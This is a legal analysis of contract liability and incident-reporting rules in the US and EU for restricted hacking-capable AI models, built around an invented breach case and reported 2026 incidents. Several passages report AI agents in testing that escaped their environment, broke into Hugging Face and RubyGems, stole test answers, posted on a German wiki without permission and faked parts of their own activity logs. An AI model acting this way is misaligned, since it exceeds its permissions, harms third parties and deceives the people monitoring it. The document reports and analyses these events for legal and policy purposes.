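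The partner will often want its access back quickly, because its security team may be halfway through repairing something. In the invented case, the partner could have replaced the shared credential within hours and asked to resume on 12 March, when nobody had yet connected the model with the break-ins. If the developer had agreed, it would have restored access without knowing what the outsiders had done or whether they had another way in. The developer would be wiser to finish reading the logs first, but the published terms don't require that.

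If trust breaks down, either side can end the relationship. Anthropic can terminate its standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. OpenAI can terminate its standard agreement for a serious breach that the customer fails to fix within 30 days. Under the addendum, serious breaches include making a false statement on the application form and failing to tell OpenAI when the answers change.

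### How the contracts divide losses

To recover money from the developer, a partner first has to show that the developer broke a promise, and the contracts contain few promises. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that they will be accurate or uninterrupted. OpenAI promises that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes and disclaims almost all other warranties.

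Both companies also exclude liability for indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits. If a partner has to close its online shop for a week while it investigates a breach, it may be able to recover the investigators' fees, but not the lost sales. OpenAI lifts this exclusion in four situations, including gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) and a breach of its own security commitments. Anthropic's standard terms lift it only for indemnities.

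Both contracts cap liability for the remaining losses at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Neither cap applies to indemnities. OpenAI also makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms don't, but California law, which governs its contracts with most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for harm it causes wilfully.

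The cap may be very low for some Glasswing partners because Anthropic promised them usage credits for Mythos Preview. A partner that used only free credits and bought nothing else from Anthropic would have paid no fees. If its agreement contained the standard cap, it could recover nothing from Anthropic outside the indemnity.

Another weak point is that OpenAI accepts no liability for "Beta Services", a clause ConductAtlas found still in force in August 2026. If a restricted model counted as a beta service, the most a partner could recover would fall from a year's fees to zero. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* offer previews and other trial versions "as-is", which changes little because Anthropic's ordinary services come on the same basis.

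The indemnities favour the developer. Both developers' standard terms protect customers mainly against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, which doesn't help a partner whose account was used to hack a hospital. The customer, in turn, agrees to cover third parties' claims against the developer that arise from the customer's data or from use that breaks the rules.

OpenAI's addendum goes further by requiring the partner to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, including reasonable legal fees, from any use of the partner's approved credentials that violates the addendum. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply to the addendum, so the partner could also have to pay OpenAI's full costs of investigating the breach. The indemnity doesn't bind government bodies that can't legally agree to it, so OpenAI may have to bear the third-party liabilities itself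 if the partner is a public agency.

### The invented case with a $3 million cap

The partner in the invented case had paid the developer $3 million over the past year. Suppose that the logistics firm wins its full $40 million from one of the two companies, which then tries to recover the money from the other. Leaving out legal costs, and assuming that both can pay, the outcomes under standard terms would be these:

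| The logistics firm wins against | Position under the contract | Developer's final share | Partner's final share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The partner | The developer kept its promises | Nothing | $40 million |
| The partner | The developer broke a promise, and the cap applies | At most $3 million | At least $37 million |
| The developer | The partner's indemnity covers the claim | Nothing | $40 million |
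| The developer | The indemnity doesn't cover the claim, but the partner broke the contract and the cap applies | At least $37 million | At most $3 million |

In the second row, the partner might not recover even the $3 million. The developer would argue that money the partner paid to an outsider is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. If the partner's contract resembles OpenAI's, it has one good way to avoid the cap, which is to claim gross negligence. It could do that and seek the full amount if the developer had ignored its own alarms while the outsiders were using the model.

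The choice between the third and fourth rows depends on whether the indemnity covers claims arising from intruders' activity. Anthropic's wording covers claims related to what the customer or its users put into the model, and to their use of it in breach of the rules. The partner would argue that the outsiders were neither the customer nor its users. Anthropic would answer that a customer is responsible for all activity under its account. An arbitrator could reasonably decide either way, and at least $37 million would depend on the decision.

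Anthropic also loses its indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from its own wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Ordinary negligence isn't one of these exceptions, but California courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's active negligence under a clause that doesn't clearly mention it.

This argument is weaker under OpenAI's addendum, which refers to any use of the credentials that violates its terms, whoever the user is. The partner is responsible for everything done with its credentials, and its contractor shared one with outsiders. A developer with that clause would have a strong claim to the whole $40 million.

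The hospital's loss makes the imbalance worse. The cap limits each side's total liability, so the partner can't recover $3 million for the logistics firm and another $3 million for the hospital. An indemnity has no such limit, so if it covers both break-ins, the partner owes $40 million, €8 million and whatever the two injured patients win.

None of this reduces what the outside victims can claim, because they never agreed to the contract. If the law makes the developer liable, the logistics firm can sue it for the full $40 million, including lost profits. If the partner can then pay only $10 million under its indemnity, counting any insurance, the developer bears the other $30 million.

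The arbitration clauses also do not bind the victims, so the logistics firm can bring its claim in open court. Both developers send disputes with customers to private arbitration, which Anthropic holds in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for others. The developer and partner would therefore probably argue in private over who finally pays, and later partners may never learn how an arbitrator interpreted the clause they signed.

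## Reporting an incident in the United States

As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A developer's legal duty to report an incident with a restricted model comes mainly from three state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Each law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and all three define that term the same way. The definition is so narrow that most, and perhaps all, of the incidents of 2026 fall outside it.

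California's SB 53 is a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, then signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53.

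### Which companies have to report

The duty falls on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol, should therefore be covered if Sol is, unless OpenAI can show that a model specialised for hacking is no longer general-purpose.

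A smaller model such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber might fall below the threshold. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't check. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but don't require it. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition.

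A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are far above that. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for not reporting.

New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such limit (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York's limit probably makes little difference for Mythos, since JPMorganChase, a Glasswing launch partner, has its headquarters in the state.

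Partners, cloud hosts and evaluators have no duty to report under these laws. Even a partner that is also a frontier developer has to report only incidents with its own models. If Google discovered a critical safety incident with Mythos while using it as a Glasswing partner, Anthropic would have to report it.

### Whether a restricted release counts as deployment

SB 53 defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes making the model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also excludes access for researching the model.

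A restricted release is normally a deployment under this definition, which sets no minimum number of users and makes no exception for handpicked customers. Glasswing partners, for example, received Mythos Preview mainly to find flaws in their own software. The exclusion did cover the access to GPT-5.4-Cyber that OpenAI gave two government evaluators. A partner that repairs its own systems while sending the developer feedback on the model is harder to classify. The classification depends on the main purpose of the access, so calling a customer an "evaluator" in the contract shouldn't be enough to qualify for the exclusion.

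A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact details to protect cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify the redactions.

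The same duty applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. It isn't clear whether that includes the Daybreak Red version of GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but it requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

A developer must report any critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models, whether or not it has deployed the model. The state's form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The fact that OpenAI had not released the prototype that attacked Hugging Face therefore would not excuse it from reporting the attack, if the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident.

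### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws list the same four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

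Unauthorised access is therefore reportable under this category only if it involves the weights and leads to injury. The people who got into Mythos Preview in April used the model but, as far as anyone knows, did not reach its weights. Even if a thief copied the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it under this category until somebody was injured, and by then the thief might have been running the model for months.

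This gap was deliberate. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, under which unauthorised access to weights also counts if it damages property, but that definition doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

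A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
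- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the outsiders in the invented case had caused $2 billion in damage, but had chosen every target and approved every step. The developer could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight, even though the humans were criminals. If so, and if the model hadn't evaded anyone's control, the attack would not fall into this category, even with a loss that large. This argument gets weaker as the model does more of the work on its own.

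None of the laws defines "loss of control". In the invented case, two hospital patients suffered serious harm after outsiders used the model, so a state could argue that the developer had lost control of who was running it. The developer would answer that the phrase means a model acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it, and that this model did what its users asked. The developer's reading seems more natural, but I know of no court that has ruled on the question.

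### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

California officials have interpreted SB 53's reporting requirement narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

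LawAI, an organisation that researches AI and the law, agrees that three of the four categories don't fit the attack, but considers the fourth, on deception, less clear. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. Outside researchers published their findings on the agents' behaviour more than two weeks after the hearing, on 26 August, so Snow could not have taken them into account in his answer.

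The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk before it could require a report, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to measure such an increase. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his vetoed bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

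### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

If an event does qualify, the developer faces these rules:

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty for a large developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
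| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

All three states set a shorter deadline if the developer finds that the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* treats this notice as separate from the ordinary report, so a developer should plan to make both.

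The starting point matters as much as the length of the deadline. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a cautious legal team some room to keep investigating before deciding that one has occurred. Illinois doesn't allow this, because its 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York gives both starting points without stating which applies if they differ, so it is safer for a developer to use the earlier one.

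These deadlines start only once the developer knows something about the incident. In the invented case, the partner took a day to tell the developer what it had discovered, and that day doesn't count against the developer.

The start date of the Illinois duty is less clear. Morrison Foerster gives 1 January 2027 as the date the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the requirements that begin on 1 January 2028. The act's text supports the earlier date, since it sets the 2028 start for safety frameworks and outside audits but no separate date for incident reports.

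A report must give the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report. These laws don't require it to warn its partners or outside victims. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the agencies may share them with other parts of government. California must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries on 1 January 2027, New York a year later and Illinois by 1 January 2029, but these would be a slow way for a hospital to learn that a model had attacked it.

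Members of the public can also report incidents to California through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A partner or victim that thinks a developer is not reporting an incident can therefore report directly to the state, subject to any confidentiality terms it has agreed to.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The original RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly give victims no right to sue for violations.

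In California, a large developer that violates its own safety framework can also face a penalty of up to $1 million. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer commits in its framework to reporting any theft of model weights to the state, it could be penalized for not reporting a theft even if nobody was hurt.

A developer may also find it hard to keep an incident secret. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Illinois has similar protection, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

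### Reporting on internal use

A large developer must also send California a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and notifies the state. New York and Illinois impose similar duties, but the state must agree to any different schedule. In all three states the summaries are confidential.

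These summaries are the only regular way a state might learn of a dangerous model before anyone outside the developer can use it. However, they report the developer's assessment of the risk, and the developer doesn't have to list incidents that fall short of the definition. OpenAI could have sent a summary in June 2026 that didn't mention its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, as long as the summary wasn't materially misleading about catastrophic risk. Whether it did so isn't public.

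### Data-breach, securities and infrastructure rules

An incident that the AI laws don't cover may still have to be reported under older data breach laws. Every state requires businesses to notify people when intruders take certain kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers. Since 1 January 2026, businesses in California have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the residents affected. A business that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a copy of the notice to the state attorney general.

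The duty to notify falls on the business that owns or licenses the data. If outsiders used a model to steal a shop's customer records, the shop, not the model's developer, would have to notify the customers under these laws. If intruders read a partner's prompts and found such personal information there, the developer would have to tell the partner immediately, because that is the rule for a company that holds data for someone else. Model weights aren't personal information, so their theft alone wouldn't trigger these laws.

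Securities rules could require a publicly traded developer, but not a privately held one, to disclose a theft of model weights. A company listed on an American stock exchange generally has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision, but the US Attorney General can postpone the disclosure to protect national security or public safety. If thieves copied Gemini's weights, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would probably have to tell the public within days, even if SB 53 didn't require it to report the theft to California.

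Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It will require covered companies in sectors such as energy, transport and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and has already moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026, so a company has to check whether the rule is in force when its incident happens.

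### Federal pre-emption

IAPP describes an executive order from late 2025 that sought to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three states' reporting duties stand unless Congress overrides them, a valid federal regulation displaces them, or a court blocks them.

In June 2026 President Trump signed another order, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The review doesn't replace mandatory incident reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that complying with federal requirements might satisfy the Illinois law if the administration went further and adopted rules on audits, incident reporting and risk assessment.

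The state laws allow for a federal substitute. California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own, and developers could then choose to follow it instead. They would still have to send New York copies of their reports. Illinois would also require the federal standard to include outside audits.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, an exception that could matter more for restricted models. If an intelligence agency became a partner and its contract prohibited the developer from disclosing incidents to anyone else, California might not receive a report of an incident even if it met the definition.

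### The April access and the invented case

The table assumes that the developer learns of the patients' injuries on 15 March 2027 and that the logistics firm discovers its own break-in the same day. It also assumes that the Illinois duty is in force and that no federal law has displaced the state rules.

| Event | State AI laws | Other US rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April 2026: outsiders begin using Mythos Preview | **No report.** SB 53 doesn't apply without access to the weights or an injury. The New York and Illinois laws aren't yet in force. | **No known duty.** Nobody has reported a theft of personal data, Anthropic is privately held and the infrastructure rule isn't in force. |
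| 1 to 11 March 2027: outsiders use the partner's credential until the developer cuts them off | **No report.** The outsiders haven't reached the weights, and the developer knows of no injury. | **No duty on these facts.** That changes if they took personal data from the partner, or if the partner is listed and the breach is material. |
| 15 March 2027: the developer learns of the logistics firm's $40 million loss | **No report.** The loss is far below $1 billion and involves no injury. | The firm may have to tell CISA by 18 March if the infrastructure rule covers it, investors by 19 March if it is listed and decides that day that the loss is material, and California residents by 14 April if the intruders took their personal data. |
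| 15 March 2027: the developer learns that the hospital's patients were harmed | **Arguable.** If this is "loss of control", reports are due in New York and Illinois by 18 March and in California by 30 March. If patients are still in imminent danger, the 24-hour deadline is 16 March. | **No duty for the developer on these facts.** The hospital is in Germany. |

The developer may therefore have no duty to tell any American authority about the break-ins. It could file a report as a precaution, which would take little effort and let the state decide whether the hospital's case qualifies. But it would have to explain in the report why the event counts as a critical safety incident. If the developer wrote "loss of control" and the injured patients' lawyers obtained the report, they could use those words as an admission. The exemption from public-records requests doesn't clearly protect the report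 from a court order, so the developer's lawyers may well advise it not to file.

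## Reporting an incident in the European Union

Since August 2025 the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has required developers to report serious incidents with their most capable models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that in July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted such a mandate for general-purpose AI. Nobody could enforce the European rule until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained powers to investigate and fine developers, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reported. This was about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

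The duty falls on the "provider" (here, the developer) of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so a smaller model such as Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is more likely to fall under the European rule than California's. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. The law firm CMS saw little doubt that Mythos would qualify in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

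Developers must report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Partners and outside victims have no such duty, but other EU laws on cybersecurity and personal data may give them as little as 24 hours to report.

### When a model is on the EU market

Most of a developer's duties under the Act depend on whether it has placed the model on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this includes giving customers access over the internet through an API (a connection between their software and the model).

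A restricted release with partners in the EU normally meets this definition. The Act sets no minimum number of customers and makes no exception for handpicked ones. Free supply also counts, so Anthropic's free usage credits don't exempt its release.

CMS was less sure about Project Glasswing. It thought that, for the original release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic could likely rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Glasswing probably wasn't that kind of testing. But if the partners weren't testing the model, they were using it for their own security work, and supplying it to a European company for that purpose looks like placing it on the market. The case for applying the Act became stronger in June, when Anthropic extended the programme to more than 15 countries and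 reportedly gave access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Act may apply to a developer even if all its partners are headquartered outside the EU. If an American bank lets its security staff in Frankfurt use a restricted model, the developer has arguably supplied it for use in the EU. A developer that wants to stay outside the Act should therefore prohibit and block use in the EU, even by American partners.

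Suppose a developer blocks its model in the EU, and somebody then uses the model to attack a German hospital. The AI Act can apply to a foreign company when the output of its AI system is used in the Union, but CMS finds it unclear whether that rule would cover a model blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. Even if it did, the rule probably wouldn't create a duty to report to the AI Office, because it refers to AI systems, meaning products built around a model, while the duty to report belongs to providers of the models themselves. The hospital would still have to report the attack to the German authorities.

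The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers. If it does so in the EU, the version with reduced refusals is therefore on the EU market too, even if no European organisation has access to Daybreak Red.

### Models still under test

The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a developer places a model on the market, except for real-world testing. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

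The 2026 incidents raised the question of whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the model escapes. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. An accidental escape doesn't fit this definition well. OpenAI's agents did leave the laboratory, but OpenAI had not planned to gather data from Hugging Face's servers, and stealing test answers was not the agents' intended purpose.

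Experts generally think the Act doesn't apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agree that the rules don't cover the testing phase and think this leaves Europeans unprotected. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment of sale. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

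The Commission disagrees. One of its officials told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model's escape from its test environment affects the EU market. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has since said publicly that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" against any provider whose loss of control affects the internal market. The Commission also told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

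The Commission's position has some support in the Act. Under Recital 115, part of the explanatory preamble, a provider should report when the "development or use" of its model causes a serious incident. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the exclusion for testing is in an article, which a recital can't override. No EU court has ruled on the point. The Commission's critics have the better argument for a prototype that is never released.

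*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend partly on which models took part. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The exclusion covers only testing before a model's release. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when the attack began, OpenAI can't rely on the exclusion for Sol's part in it.

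An attack by a prototype alone would be harder to bring under the Act, unless the prototype came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale. Outsiders rarely know whether it did, so the AI Office would have to ask. The Office seems to be gathering evidence for its own theory. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

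### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible measures to correct them. It must do so without undue delay, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

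- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is serious and can't be reversed
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than California's "critical safety incident". One serious injury is enough, and the authorities don't have to show that anyone accessed the weights or that the developer lost control of the model. The definition also doesn't require the harm to happen in the EU.

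The definition is also vague. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined, which has drawn complaints from industry. The Commission has published draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft counts a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. If the AI Office took the same approach to general-purpose models, the theft of one patient's file probably wouldn't count, while the theft of a whole hospital's records might.

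Most of the 2026 incidents were break-ins that did not obviously cause any of the four results. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the definition arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack for this reason. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. A court could decide that the Commission has added a fifth category that the legislators left out.

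In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The site's operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI told AFP that its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares writes that the Act required one. Euractiv is more cautious in the body of its article and notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Four days without new accounts isn't obviously serious harm to property, so OpenAI could defend not reporting the incident under the Act, though it would have more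 difficulty under the guidelines.

### The Code of Practice's deadlines

The Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. The Act itself sets no number of days, but the Code sets a limit for each type of incident, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Latest date for the first report |
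| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Under the Code, the developer should report immediately and, except in exceptional circumstances, no later than these dates. It should report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

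The five-day rule covers the largest gap in the American laws. A signatory whose weights were copied by thieves would have to tell the AI Office within five days even if nobody was hurt, but it might never have to tell California. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a theft without further harm isn't a serious incident.

The developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports set out the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The Commission's published template for these reports repeats that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signatories must keep records of the incident for at least five years, which should help a victim who takes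 a long time to trace an attack to a model.

Near misses, where something went wrong but caused no serious harm, don't need their own report, but they still have consequences under the Code, as Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A developer must take near misses into account when it identifies systemic risks. If they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must reassess its whole safety framework. Near misses can also oblige it to update the model report, in which it describes a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI noticed in late May looks like a near miss. An updated model report could alert the AI Office to such an event before a worse one followed, but not within days.

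OpenAI seems to have met the five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face incident, if it applied. On 20 July the company linked its agents to the attack, and it went public the next day. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July. It published its findings on 30 July, but the officials didn't give the exact day on which it informed them. The AI Office's complaint was that OpenAI's disclosure was insufficient, not that it was slow, and the office began asking for more information, Fischer and Presta report.

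### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki, the German site that its agents had used as a message board (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*). He would not say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission also did not say which provision OpenAI had filed it under.

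Article 55(1)(c) is the most obvious provision to apply, but Hennis finds it hard to fit the wiki incident into the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a little-used wiki with agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. The closest match is a cybersecurity breach. The Brussels Times reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post, and that they got around its restrictions, but calling the breach "serious" would be hard to justify. The agents also appear to have been in training or testing at the time, so the argument about scope applies here too.

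Hennis suggests that OpenAI filed the report anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and because the Code makes reporting less risky by not treating it as an admission of wrongdoing. The company also had little to gain from arguing over technicalities about the wiki while the Commission was asking it about Hugging Face.

If the Act did require the report, OpenAI may have filed it late, since it had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the story appeared in September. If OpenAI already knew on 22 June, when its agents' main activity stopped, that they were responsible, and if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline was 27 June. A voluntary report has no deadline, so OpenAI has good reason to leave the legal basis unclear.

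### What partners and victims must report

Four other EU laws may require a report from a partner, a victim or the maker of the software that an intruder exploited. NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, DORA covers the financial sector, the GDPR protects personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | First deadline | Later deadlines |
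| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing | Significant incidents | 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report a month after that |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Major IT incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Update within 72 hours of the first report, final report a month after the update |
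| GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | Data breaches, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | People at high risk must be told without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours, then a final report |

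Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A partner that has lost control of its access may meet this test even if its own systems are working normally, because outsiders with a model that can break into computers could do considerable damage elsewhere. The partner should therefore consider reporting a stolen credential before anyone has found a victim. A bank in the same position follows DORA instead of NIS2.

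Victims' deadlines don't depend on whether the attacker used AI. A hospital has to report once it knows about the break-in, even if it takes months to find out that a restricted model was involved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that create a high risk, so anyone handling an incident should check whether the proposal has become law.

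The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. They cover flaws that a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission. The thousands of flaws that Glasswing partners found in authorised tests therefore don't have to be reported unless somebody uses them in an attack.

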